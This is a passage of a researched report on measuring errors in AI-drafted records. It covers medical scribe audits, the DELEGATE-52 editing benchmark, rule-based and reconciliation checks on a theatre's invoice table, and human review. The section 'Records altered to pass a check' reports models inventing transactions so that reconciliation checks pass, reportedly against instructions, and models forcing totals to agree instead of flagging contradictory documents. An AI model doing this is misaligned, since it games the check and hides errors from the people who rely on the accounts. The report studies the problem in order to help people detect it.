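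But the products do differ, as Biro and colleagues' two scribes were 29 percentage points apart under the same reviewing procedure. A scribe's inputs also matter. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that received video as well as sound while recording patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Only 10 of those errors (22%) were omissions, which is close to Fox and colleagues' share, though apparently for a quite different reason.

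One type's share of all errors can mislead even when everyone agrees on the count. In Biro and colleagues' study, product A made 55 omissions and 11 other errors, while product B made 33 omissions and 28 other errors. If B's maker had cut the other errors to 11 and left the omissions unchanged, omissions would have risen from 54% to 75% of B's errors even though the product had improved.

The share of notes with an omission is easier to interpret for anyone choosing a scribe. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. They cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The figures are close, but this could easily be a coincidence, because Fox and colleagues used a strict panel of models as reviewers, while the doctors in the pilot relied on their own judgement.

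### Sentences, notes and detectors

The lowest hallucination rate in the range at the start, 1.47%, matches a result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors took part, two per note. They checked each AI-written note sentence by sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences. They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant information that the note had omitted.

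To compare this with a rate per note, start with the 450 notes, which averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

or about 35%. A rate that sounds twenty times lower than Fox and colleagues' 31.3% could thus describe notes of similar quality. The real share was probably below 35%, because the hallucinations clustered. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, and one of these, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another experiment on the same number of notes produced nine.

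The doctors marked nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The omission percentage is only about twice the hallucination percentage because it is a share of transcript sentences, and transcripts have far more sentences than notes. Omissions made up 90% of all the errors the doctors marked and 77% of those that could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues' results therefore agree with the audits in which omissions were the most common error. Their 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, including some with methods the team later rejected, so it is not the error rate of any one product. Fox and colleagues also class the study as vendor-affiliated.

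Error rates can differ by a factor of four even when reviewers check the same notes and count in the same unit. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who were all affiliated with the company whose scribe they tested. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the scribe's notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. These figures alone don't show whether the clinicians overlooked errors or the software flagged passages that a doctor would reasonably accept.

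Another vendor's research team obtained a similar gap by redefining hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) concerns SOAP notes, a common format with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. It argues that a good note puts the patient's words into medical terms and may draw conclusions that nobody stated. For example, if a patient says "I get out of breath on the stairs", the note might record "exertional dyspnoea", a phrase that a very literal checker would not find in the transcript. When the team counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the share of content flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, according to Fox and colleagues.

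The argument is convincing for vocabulary but less so for diagnoses, where a "reasonable" inference can put a conclusion in the record that the doctor considered and rejected. A checker who wants to allow the first kind of inference and catch the second needs a rule for telling them apart, and readers can't tell from a single hallucination rate what that rule was. Fox and colleagues' strict panel also accepted justified inference, so its results are more comparable with the 9.1% than with the 35.2%.

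Completeness figures can hide the same sort of choice. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of relevant information but counted omissions as defects only if they were major or critical.

In response, a hospital can measure the error rate in its own notes using a published standard. For the whole audit, model calls cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note, not counting the time needed to produce the notes. Small samples will not distinguish similar products, though. With 115 notes, the confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two scribes whose true rates differ by ten points.

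### Notes written by physicians

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes in their own study averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. These slightly lower figures don't establish that the AI notes were better, because different reviewers produced the two sets of numbers, and a change of reviewer can easily move a count by more than the difference between them. A fair comparison needs the same people to judge both kinds of note without knowing which is which. Fox and colleagues had no physician-written notes for comparison, so their audit can't show whether an AI scribe makes a clinic's records better or worse.

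Two studies compared AI notes with physicians' notes using versions of the same scale, PDQI-9, and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers use the scale to score qualities such as thoroughness and organisation. Palm, Pepin and colleagues (2025), who have ties to the vendor of the AI scribe they tested, found the scribe's notes more thorough and better organised than physicians' notes. Reviewers preferred the AI's note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. They also reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

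Some of the flagged statements behind that 20% may have been true. A doctor who was in the room has little reason to invent things, and she can write down what she saw or remembered without saying it aloud. If some were true, the same rule would also overstate the physicians' error rate relative to the AI's.

The other study came from the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel. It compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardised primary-care cases. HealthDay reports that people's notes scored higher in all five. The gap was widest in a case of acute back pain, where people scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI scored 20.3. According to UW Medicine (2026), the AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Palm and colleagues' scribe had beaten physicians on two of these qualities.

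Different products and cases may explain some of the contradiction, but the scale itself may explain more. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two raters used PDQI-9 to score the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were barely correlated (0.07). Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that researchers at Suki, which sells an AI scribe, argue that the scale misses significant errors. Suki has a commercial interest in how people grade scribes, but the low agreement between raters supports its criticism.

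Notes with known faults can also receive high broad quality ratings. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six products it tested but rated every product's notes "good" or "excellent".

Counting errors one by one gives a clearer comparison. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) did this for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. A discharge summary tells the patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Twenty-two physicians reviewed summaries written by a model and by doctors, without knowing which were which. Each summary received two reviews. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors, and the doctors' averaged 1.82. The reviewers still rated the two sets similarly for overall quality and had no clear preference.

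The reviewers also scored potential harm from 0 to 7. Individual errors were about equally harmful on average, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. Whole summaries averaged 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the doctors, most likely because the model made more errors. Both averages are low, and only one summary, written by the model, scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The team did its analysis in July 2024, so the results are for models that are now more than two years old.

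A more recent pilot tested summaries in everyday use, but without a comparison group. Doctors on a 24-bed unit in California received AI drafts every morning for ten weeks in 2025. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. One doctor rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment was already complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers judged that the same omission posed no risk.

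## How repeated editing damages a document

The treasurer of a sports club may ask a model to change the same ledger every week. Each edit starts from the result of the last one, so if the model damages an entry in March, every later version will contain the damage until somebody notices it. In April 2026, Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which describes DELEGATE-52, a test of how much damage builds up in this way.

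### A round trip with a ledger

Laban and colleagues grade a model's editing by asking it to make an edit and then reverse it. A model that does both perfectly returns the original document, so the original can serve as the reference answer. Having experts prepare the correct result for each of thousands of edits would cost too much.

One of their documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model must split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it must merge those files into one ledger in date order. A program compares the merged ledger with the original, and the score falls if the model has dropped a payment or changed an amount.

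The team wrote a separate program for each type of document to compare the two texts. A character-by-character comparison would penalise a recipe for giving 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, which is harmless, but barely register a change from 200 g to 800 g. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. The team also tried using GPT 5.4 to judge similarity. Its ratings matched the programs' scores only moderately well, and it tended to score damaged documents too highly when they still looked like the original.

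The merged ledger, including any errors, then goes through another round trip, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions with the model, the score is

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{10})$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{10}$ is the document after the tenth round trip, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the comparison program's result, from 0 to 1. The comparison is always with the original, so damage from the second round trip still counts after the tenth.

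The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With each document, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need. For the ledger, these include the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses.

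A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits by whether the model had attempted the task. The model had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them. The attempt was only partial in 16.7%, which probably makes the scores slightly too high, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse.

### Scores after 20 interactions

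The team tested 19 models. These six show the range:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. The 25% is a share of content, not a frequency, although IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* describes the best models as corrupting data about a quarter of the time.

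Results varied greatly by field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with essentially no loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields, and Python was the only field where most models met it.

Code is repetitive and has a strict format, which seems to help. In separate tests of single round trips with GPT 5.2, scores averaged 97.3% for science and engineering documents, 91.5% for structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9% for everyday documents such as calendars. Edits that split and merged files or sorted items into categories tended to score lower, and the ledger task involves both. But the correlations between type of edit and score were very weak, so the type of edit is a poor guide to whether a request will go wrong.

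A short trial can also mislead someone choosing a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored less than half a point apart after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

The team varied the conditions for GPT 5.4 in several ways:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
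| Basic tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The two rows on document length come from a smaller experiment with one model, five fields and no irrelevant files, so they are best compared with each other. The team cut long documents down to several sizes and used the same edits at each size. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. These estimates are rough because the experiment was small. But many working documents are longer than 10,000 tokens, so the main test may understate the loss in ordinary files.

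Irrelevant files made little difference at first. By the end of the test, GPT 5.4 scored about six points higher without them, and three older GPT models scored between three and eight points higher. This is one of the few findings users can act on immediately, by giving the model only the files it needs.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness, which is software that lets a model read and write files and run Python programs. All four did worse with these tools, by an average of six points. This result is more surprising, because a model without tools has to write out the whole document again for every edit and can make a mistake in any line, while a model with tools could change one line and leave the rest alone.

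One reason is that the models often didn't use the tools in ways that would have helped. GPT 5.4 ran code in only 45% of cases and wrote files out by hand in most of the others. Using the tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to read. Mihai Criveti, the chief architect of IBM's agent software, said in IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* that many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens. However, the experiment tested only a simple harness. Software that blocked changes outside the column a user had named would prevent some of this damage whatever the model did.

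### Rare, large losses

A few round trips did most of the damage to documents, while many did almost none. Laban and colleagues found that round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss. For the other models, the share was between 83% and 97%. These sudden drops are not visible in GPT 5.4's average score, which falls smoothly from one round trip to the next.

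About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no severe failure in ten round trips. Severe failures lowered the score by 26.4 points per run when averaged over all runs, so the 55% of runs with at least one lost about 48 points to them on average. The overall score of 71.5% therefore averages documents in fairly good condition with documents that had about half their content lost or wrong. Better models had severe failures in fewer runs, with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 96% for GPT 4o.

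The uneven damage also makes it hard to predict a long run from a short one. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If it kept 94.3% of the remaining content each time, the score after ten would be

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

or about 56%. The measured score was 71.5%, so later round trips did less damage than the first.

Some of this gap probably arises because some documents are easier to edit than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% on every round trip. The average after one round trip is still 94.3%, but after ten it is about 65% because the easy half is still intact.

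Repetition probably limited the damage in the main test. Most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment on 50 documents, one per field, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated a single edit ten times and at 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues therefore expect ten different edits to do more damage than their main test shows. The loss also continued past 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% when they extended the test to 100.

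A few good edits therefore give the treasurer only weak evidence that the next one will be good. About three-quarters of the GPT 5.4 runs with a severe failure had none in the first round trip, so if she checked its first edit carefully and trusted the model from then on, she would miss most of these failures. Checking a random tenth of the edits isn't much better. If a single edit did the damage, she has a 90% chance of missing it, so she would need to check a much larger share to find rare failures reliably.

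She would do better to compare the current ledger with a copy from before the editing began, since that checks all the edits at once. Because severe failures damage many entries, a small sample may be enough. If 30% of the original entries are now wrong or missing, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. She has to draw the sample from the old ledger, because deleted entries don't appear in the current one.

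This gets harder once the ledger includes changes the treasurer asked for, because she has to tell them apart from the damage. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that organisations should save a plain-text file of the output at every stage. With those files, the treasurer could find the edit that caused the problem and go back to the version before it. She could also try a round trip on a copy of her ledger before giving the model the real one.

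### Deletion and alteration

A damaged document may have lost content, or it may still have the content in an incorrect form. Laban and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of each type by counting items, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If a ledger goes in with 100 entries and comes back with 90, they attribute 10 points of loss to deletion. If its score is 75%, they attribute the other 15 points to alteration. (They call this part "corruption", a word they also use for the total.)

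Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so most of the damage those two caused was wrong or invented content.

The counting method can misclassify deletion as alteration. If a model drops five of 100 entries and invents five others, the total is still 100, so the method counts no deletions. The team also labelled individual failures by type and found smaller differences between models. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. By either method, stronger models seem to delete less and alter more.

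Deletion is usually easier to notice than a small change. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a case in which an AI agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. A single case can't show how often this happens. A professor will soon notice that a year of notes is missing, but is much less likely to notice that one date in them has changed.

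Simple checks have the same weakness. Greene also recommends checking the word count of any document that should stay the same. This will catch a missing page, but not a ledger payment changed from £200 to £800, because the number of words stays the same. If better models mostly alter content, a word count will catch a smaller share of the damage they do.

### What the scores leave out

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the edit was right. Suppose the model puts a hotel bill in the equipment file when it splits the ledger. When it merges the files, the bill returns to its place by date, and the ledger matches the original. The treasurer would still have the wrong total for the club's travel costs. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how well content survives a pair of edits and can't grade either edit separately. It also can't cover tasks with no exact reverse,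 such as shortening a report or improving its style.

In other ways the test is harsher than much office work. Nobody looks at the document between edits, and the model can't ask questions or receive corrections. Many edits reorganise the whole document, whereas a treasurer may only want to add this week's payments.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The notes describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure a model's overall capability, whether it completes tasks successfully, or how users fare. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the results for the five best models in the paper, and the loss for Python at under 1%.

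Microsoft also cautions that the basic harness is not typical of commercial systems, which can check a model's work and use tools built for particular document types. This is a fair point about the experiment, but the notes include no measurements of how much damage those systems prevent. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells AI tools for editing documents. Without a comparable test of commercial products, buyers have little basis for assuming that those products have solved the problem.

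The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since. Those models may well do better, given that the score rose from 14.7% for the tested version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released only 16 months later. It is unknown whether the severe failures have become rare enough to trust a model with an important ledger.

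*The Last Mile Is the File* (September 2026) introduces a more recent benchmark, OfficeEditBench, which tests edits such as changing dates, formulas and slide content. It checks the content that should change separately from the content that should stay the same, so it can catch a bad edit that a round trip would hide. Some of its harder tasks involve late amendments or partly approved changes, and in eight of them the model has to ask for clarification before it starts.

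A model can also change too little. If a scientist corrects an improvement in a results table from 12% to 2%, a later sentence that calls the improvement "large" has to change too. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models carry such corrections through scientific manuscripts. On the hardest cases, where the affected sentence doesn't repeat the corrected fact directly, the best of five systems missed about 30% of the necessary changes. Telling a model to change nothing except the figure might protect the rest of the manuscript from corruption, but it would leave the outdated sentence in place.

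## Checks by fixed rules and by comparison with the source

Comparing this month's ledger with an old copy, as the treasurer does, needs no judgement, so a program can do it and will give the same result every time. Several other checks work in the same way and take little enough computing to run on every record. Each one misses certain errors, but these are usually predictable.

### An invoice table with five errors

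Suppose a small theatre keeps a table of its suppliers' invoices, with two rows for January that the treasurer has already checked. She gives a model five February invoices and asks it to add a row for each. Staff stamp an entry number on every invoice when it arrives, amounts are in pounds, and value added tax (VAT) is 20%. The last column shows the model's errors.

| Entry | Supplier | Invoice date | Category | Net | VAT | Total | Error |
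|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Harbour Timber | 2026-01-08 | Scenery | 150.00 | 30.00 | 180.00 | |
| 102 | Lowe Electrical | 2026-01-15 | Equipment | 400.00 | 80.00 | 480.00 | The category was Repairs until the model edited the table |
| 103 | Pike Printing | 2026-02-30 | Publicity | 200.00 | 40.00 | 240.00 | The invoice date is 3 February |
| 104 | Harbour Timber | 2026-02-06 | Scenery | 350.00 | 70.00 | 402.00 | The total is 420.00 |
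| 105 | Lowe Electrical | 2026-02-12 | Repairs | 120.00 | 24.00 | 144.00 | |
| 106 | Marsh Costumes | 2026-02-13 | Costumes | 500.00 | 100.00 | 600.00 | The invoice date is 17 February; 13 February is the delivery date |
| (107) | | | | | | | The model left out an invoice from Pike Printing for 96.00 |

The delivery date is the most awkward of these errors because it is a real date from the right page, and the treasurer would work out the payment deadline from it without noticing the mistake.

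### Rules for one field or several

A format rule tests whether a value has the right form, and a range rule tests whether it falls within set limits. The theatre's program might require a real calendar date from the past year, an amount above zero and a category from an approved list. It would reject 30 February and accept everything else, including the category "Equipment", which is on the list.

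Some values include the information needed to check them, such as the two check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN). To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, converts letters to digits and divides by 97, which should leave a remainder of 1. Misreading one digit changes the number by $d \times 10^k$, where $d$ is between 1 and 9. Because 97 is prime and divides neither $d$ nor any power of 10, the remainder always changes. The test catches every single-digit misreading, but it can't detect a valid IBAN that belongs to the wrong supplier.

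Other rules compare fields. For example, net plus VAT must equal the total. Entry 104 fails this rule because 350 plus 70 is 420, not the recorded total, but the failure doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. A rule can also compare rows, for example by checking for gaps in the entry numbers. This would have caught the missing invoice if it had been number 105, but the model dropped the last invoice, so the remaining numbers have no gap.

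Language models are much less reliable than fixed rules for this kind of arithmetic check. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bundles of synthetic business documents, some with planted contradictions. When an invoice's subtotal, tax and total did not add up, the models identified the problem in 60% of attempts. They may have noticed it more often, because they also had to choose the right label from a list of 23. A one-line rule will find this error every time if the three numbers are recorded correctly in the table.

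Rules can raise false alarms too, especially when a value is missing. Marques and colleagues include a sample report from the Portuguese reimbursement scheme that compares a solar installation's power across three documents. Two list 3 kW and the invoice lists no figure, so the system reports a mismatch and asks for a manual check. Some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, which were mostly minor or false alarms.

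The greater risk is that a table looks more reliable because it follows the rules. In the endometriosis study, Li and colleagues used a program to check that every field in the models' output was complete and of the right type, and to convert categories to standard terms. They don't report how many errors the program caught. The best model still got about 26 of the 185 fields wrong per report. Most of the fields were categories, where a wrong answer can easily be an approved term.

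### Totals and an independent account

A control total is a sum that somebody works out separately from the record. If the treasurer adds up the five paper invoices before giving them to the model, she gets £1,500. The model's February rows come to £1,386. She can tell from the £114 difference that something is wrong, but not which row to check, because the difference combines £18 from the wrong total with £96 from the missing invoice.

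Reconciliation compares the individual items as well. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) defines it as tying two sources together, identifying the differences, and explaining or correcting them. PyStatsV1, a set of teaching materials, gives a typical procedure for matching a ledger to a bank statement. The program pairs items by transaction number where possible, then by amount, description and a range of dates. It lists unmatched items as exceptions. The exercise includes a planted bank fee with no ledger entry, so students can check that it appears on the list.

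The theatre's bank statement shows payments of £240, £420, £144, £600 and £96. The program matches three of them with rows in the table. That leaves £402 unmatched in the table and £420 and £96 unmatched on the statement, so the treasurer can find both errors.

A bank statement does not include the theatre's categories or the suppliers' invoice dates, so reconciliation can't test those. The same limit applies to a check that Moriarity (2026), in *Claude is my accountant now*, describes. He had Claude Opus 4.5 prepare a year's accounts for a software business with about $20,000 in revenue. He then compared the closing cash figure with the balances at his bank and payment processor, and they agreed to the cent. This covers more than it might seem to, because opening cash, plus the year's profit, minus payments to the two partners, gives the closing figure:

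$$1{,}822.96 + 14{,}905.74 - 14{,}000.00 = 2{,}728.70$$

Leaving out an expense would have broken the match. But if Claude had recorded a $500 payment to a partner as a business expense, profit and partner payments would both have been $500 too low, and closing cash would still have matched. The partners pay tax on the profit, so the error would have affected their tax.

The second figure also has to be independent of the record. A model can get a total wrong even when the rows are right. In *FinBalance*, when a program added up the entries that the model DeepSeek Chat wrote, the resulting balance sheet was correct in 47.3% of cases. The balance sheet that the model wrote itself was correct in only 6.7%. So it makes sense to have a program calculate totals from the rows. But those totals will always agree with the rows, so the agreement is not evidence that the rows are correct.

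Programs find differences easily, but explaining them often takes judgement. Benchek and colleagues had accountants write tasks for nine recent models, with a list of criteria for each answer. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the criteria. Across all 160 tasks, no model got more than 2.6% fully right on all eight attempts.

The Portuguese scheme's comparison of invoices with applicants' claims works in a similar way. Reviewers could supposedly skip 76% of manual checks, but their productivity rose by only about 20% after the system came in, partly because checking these fields was just one part of their work. The comparison would also pass a forged invoice that matched the claim.

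### Comparing files, checksums and round trips

The model should have left January's rows unchanged when it added February's. A file comparison program lists every line that differs between the old and new tables. Here it lists entry 102, which has "Repairs" in one version and "Equipment" in the other. The earlier checks all missed this change because both words are on the approved list and the bank doesn't record categories. The treasurer needs a saved copy of the old table for this check, and it doesn't show whether the new rows are right.

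A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The treasurer could calculate one for the January rows before and after the edit. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one character will in practice produce a different code. The code is only 64 characters long, however large the file is, so it is easy to keep somewhere the model can't alter it. However, a different code shows only that something changed. An extra space or software that re-sorts the rows will change the code just as a changed price will.

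A simple comparison doesn't help when the edit is supposed to change every line, such as converting the whole table for a different accounting program. A round trip, the method behind DELEGATE-52, can test such an edit by having the model convert the table and then convert it back. But this tests only the conversion, so even if the model does both steps perfectly, the theatre's table will return with all five errors.

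The treasurer could also test the February edit this way, by asking the model in a new session to delete the February rows it had added. Comparing the result with the old January table would reveal the changed category, but not the errors in the February rows, because those rows would have been deleted.

### Finding each value in its source

The treasurer can have the model return, for every value, the exact words it relied on and the page they came from. A program then searches the page for those words and checks that they convert to the recorded value. For entry 103, the page has "3 February 2026", which converts to 2026-02-03 rather than the recorded date, so the program flags the row. It also flags 402.00, which does not appear on the timber invoice. To catch the missing invoice, the program has to check that every page has a row. It can't test the categories, because the treasurer chose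 them and they don't appear on the invoices.

A careless search of the source can confirm a wrong value. A search for "80.00" will find it inside "480.00" unless the program requires the whole number to match. If the program searches OCR text instead of the page image, it will also confirm any character the OCR software misread.

The delivery date passes the search because 13 February is on the invoice. To reject it, a checker has to read the word "Delivered" next to it. Li and colleagues recommend software that links each value to its source text, so that a reviewer can check the value without rereading the whole report. If the passage were highlighted, the treasurer would have a good chance of noticing the label.

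Models often cite the wrong evidence for a correct value. When Tumpati and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of its entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Instructing it more firmly to cite the right ones reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. An entry failed if its list of documents differed at all from the reference answer, so some may have failed over a single extra invoice. Even so, a record that cites a source for every value may need a good deal of checking.

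### A second, independent reading

In double extraction, two readers copy the same documents without seeing each other's work. A program lists the fields where they differ, and a third person settles each difference by checking the document. The typists transcribed the register of US doctors this way. In the research that Garza and colleagues pooled, two typists had about half the error rate of one.

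A careful second reading of the theatre's five invoices would reveal the impossible date, the wrong total and the missing invoice. It would also reveal the delivery date error if the second reader chose the right date. A second model might choose the wrong one too, since a confusing layout could mislead both models. The second reading would miss the changed category because it would not include January's invoices.

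An error gets through only if both readers record the same wrong value. If the first reader is wrong with probability $e_1$ and the second with probability $e_2$, their errors are independent, and $q$ is the chance that two wrong values are the same, the share of fields with an undetected error is

$$e_1 \times e_2 \times q$$

Li and colleagues found that a person and a model made different kinds of errors, so pairing them looks promising. If the research assistant's errors (1.6% of fields) and the best model's (14%) were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.22% of fields, or 0.4 fields per report, compared with about 3 fields per report for the assistant alone.

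The third person would have to settle about 28 disagreements per report. The assistant would be right in about 25 of them, so the third person could easily get used to siding with her and miss the few cases where the model was right. The study did not test this arrangement. Both readers probably make more errors on difficult reports, in which case more errors would go unnoticed than calculated.

For the theatre's table, the results of all these checks are:

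| Check | Impossible date | Wrong total | Missing invoice | Changed category | Delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rules across fields | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Matching to bank payments | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Comparison with the old file | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
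| Adding and then deleting the rows | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Searching the page for each value | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Second reading of the new invoices | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught if the second reader picks the right date |

Format rules, bank matching and a file comparison together catch four of the five errors, and a program can run all three in seconds. Catching the fifth, the error in the delivery date, requires a person or another system to read the invoice.

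### Records altered to pass a check

These results assume that the model doesn't adjust the record to suit the check. Suppose the treasurer tells the model that February should come to £1,500 and asks it to try again. The model could reread the invoices and find its mistakes, or it could invent a row for "Sundry supplies" at £95 net, £19 VAT and £114 in total. The VAT is exactly 20%, the three amounts add up, and the table now comes to £1,500, so it passes the control total check it failed before, even though it contains one more error.

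Passing a check is good evidence that a record is correct only if a wrong record would probably have failed. When the model has access to the target and can write anything in the table, a wrong record can pass almost as easily as a correct one.

Something similar reportedly happened in AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the New York research team Penrose Labs. Models had to keep a real software company's books, using a year of its financial data, and Penrose compared their results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

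The models still kept passing the test's reconciliation checks. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, readers quoted Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". According to another quotation in the discussion, Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The quotations are second-hand and don't include the number of invented transactions, so it isn't clear how much of the half-million-dollar gap was due to this. Newer models may behave differently.

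Human bookkeepers do this too, and one participant in the discussion noted that such an item is called a plug entry. If the row is marked "unexplained difference, £114", the next reader knows where to look, but a label like "Sundry supplies" hides the problem.

Feedback from a check can help a model correct its errors even when it doesn't reveal the right answer. In one *FinBalance* experiment, a program compared each model's balance sheet with the one implied by the model's own entries. If they disagreed, the program reported the differences and the model had one chance to revise its answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested.

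The same experiment included 23 sets of documents in which the documents within each set contradicted each other. The right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, correct identification of the contradictions fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash (3 of the 23 sets), 17 for Qwen 3 235B (4 sets) and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (12 sets). The fall for Gemini was not statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues explain that the feedback pushed models towards making the numbers agree when they should have questioned the documents. A second round of feedback improved Gemini's balance sheet score by only about 3 more points, while its loss on contradictions grew from 13 points to almost 22.

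This suggests looking for contradictions in the documents before asking a model to fix its totals. The treasurer can also withhold the bank figures from the model and tell it that it may leave a difference unexplained for her to investigate. A program can check that every row points to an invoice and that no two rows point to the same one. The "Sundry supplies" row would fail this check because no invoice supports it, and matching the rows to the bank statement would show that the theatre never made a payment of £114.

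## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

The wrong date in the theatre's table passed the fixed checks because it was a real date from the right invoice. A person usually has to catch that kind of error, and organisations that use AI drafts often say that a member of staff reads each one before it becomes a record. In a hospital, a doctor's signature is the evidence that someone has read the draft.

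A doctor's signature on a note shows that she approved it, but not what share of the draft's errors she found. To measure that, researchers have to know which errors the draft contained. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where a few teams have kept the unedited drafts or tested doctors on drafts with known errors. This evidence may not fully apply to other work, because a doctor often remembers the patient, while a clerk checking an invoice has usually never met the supplier.

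### Additions and abbreviations in an emergency department

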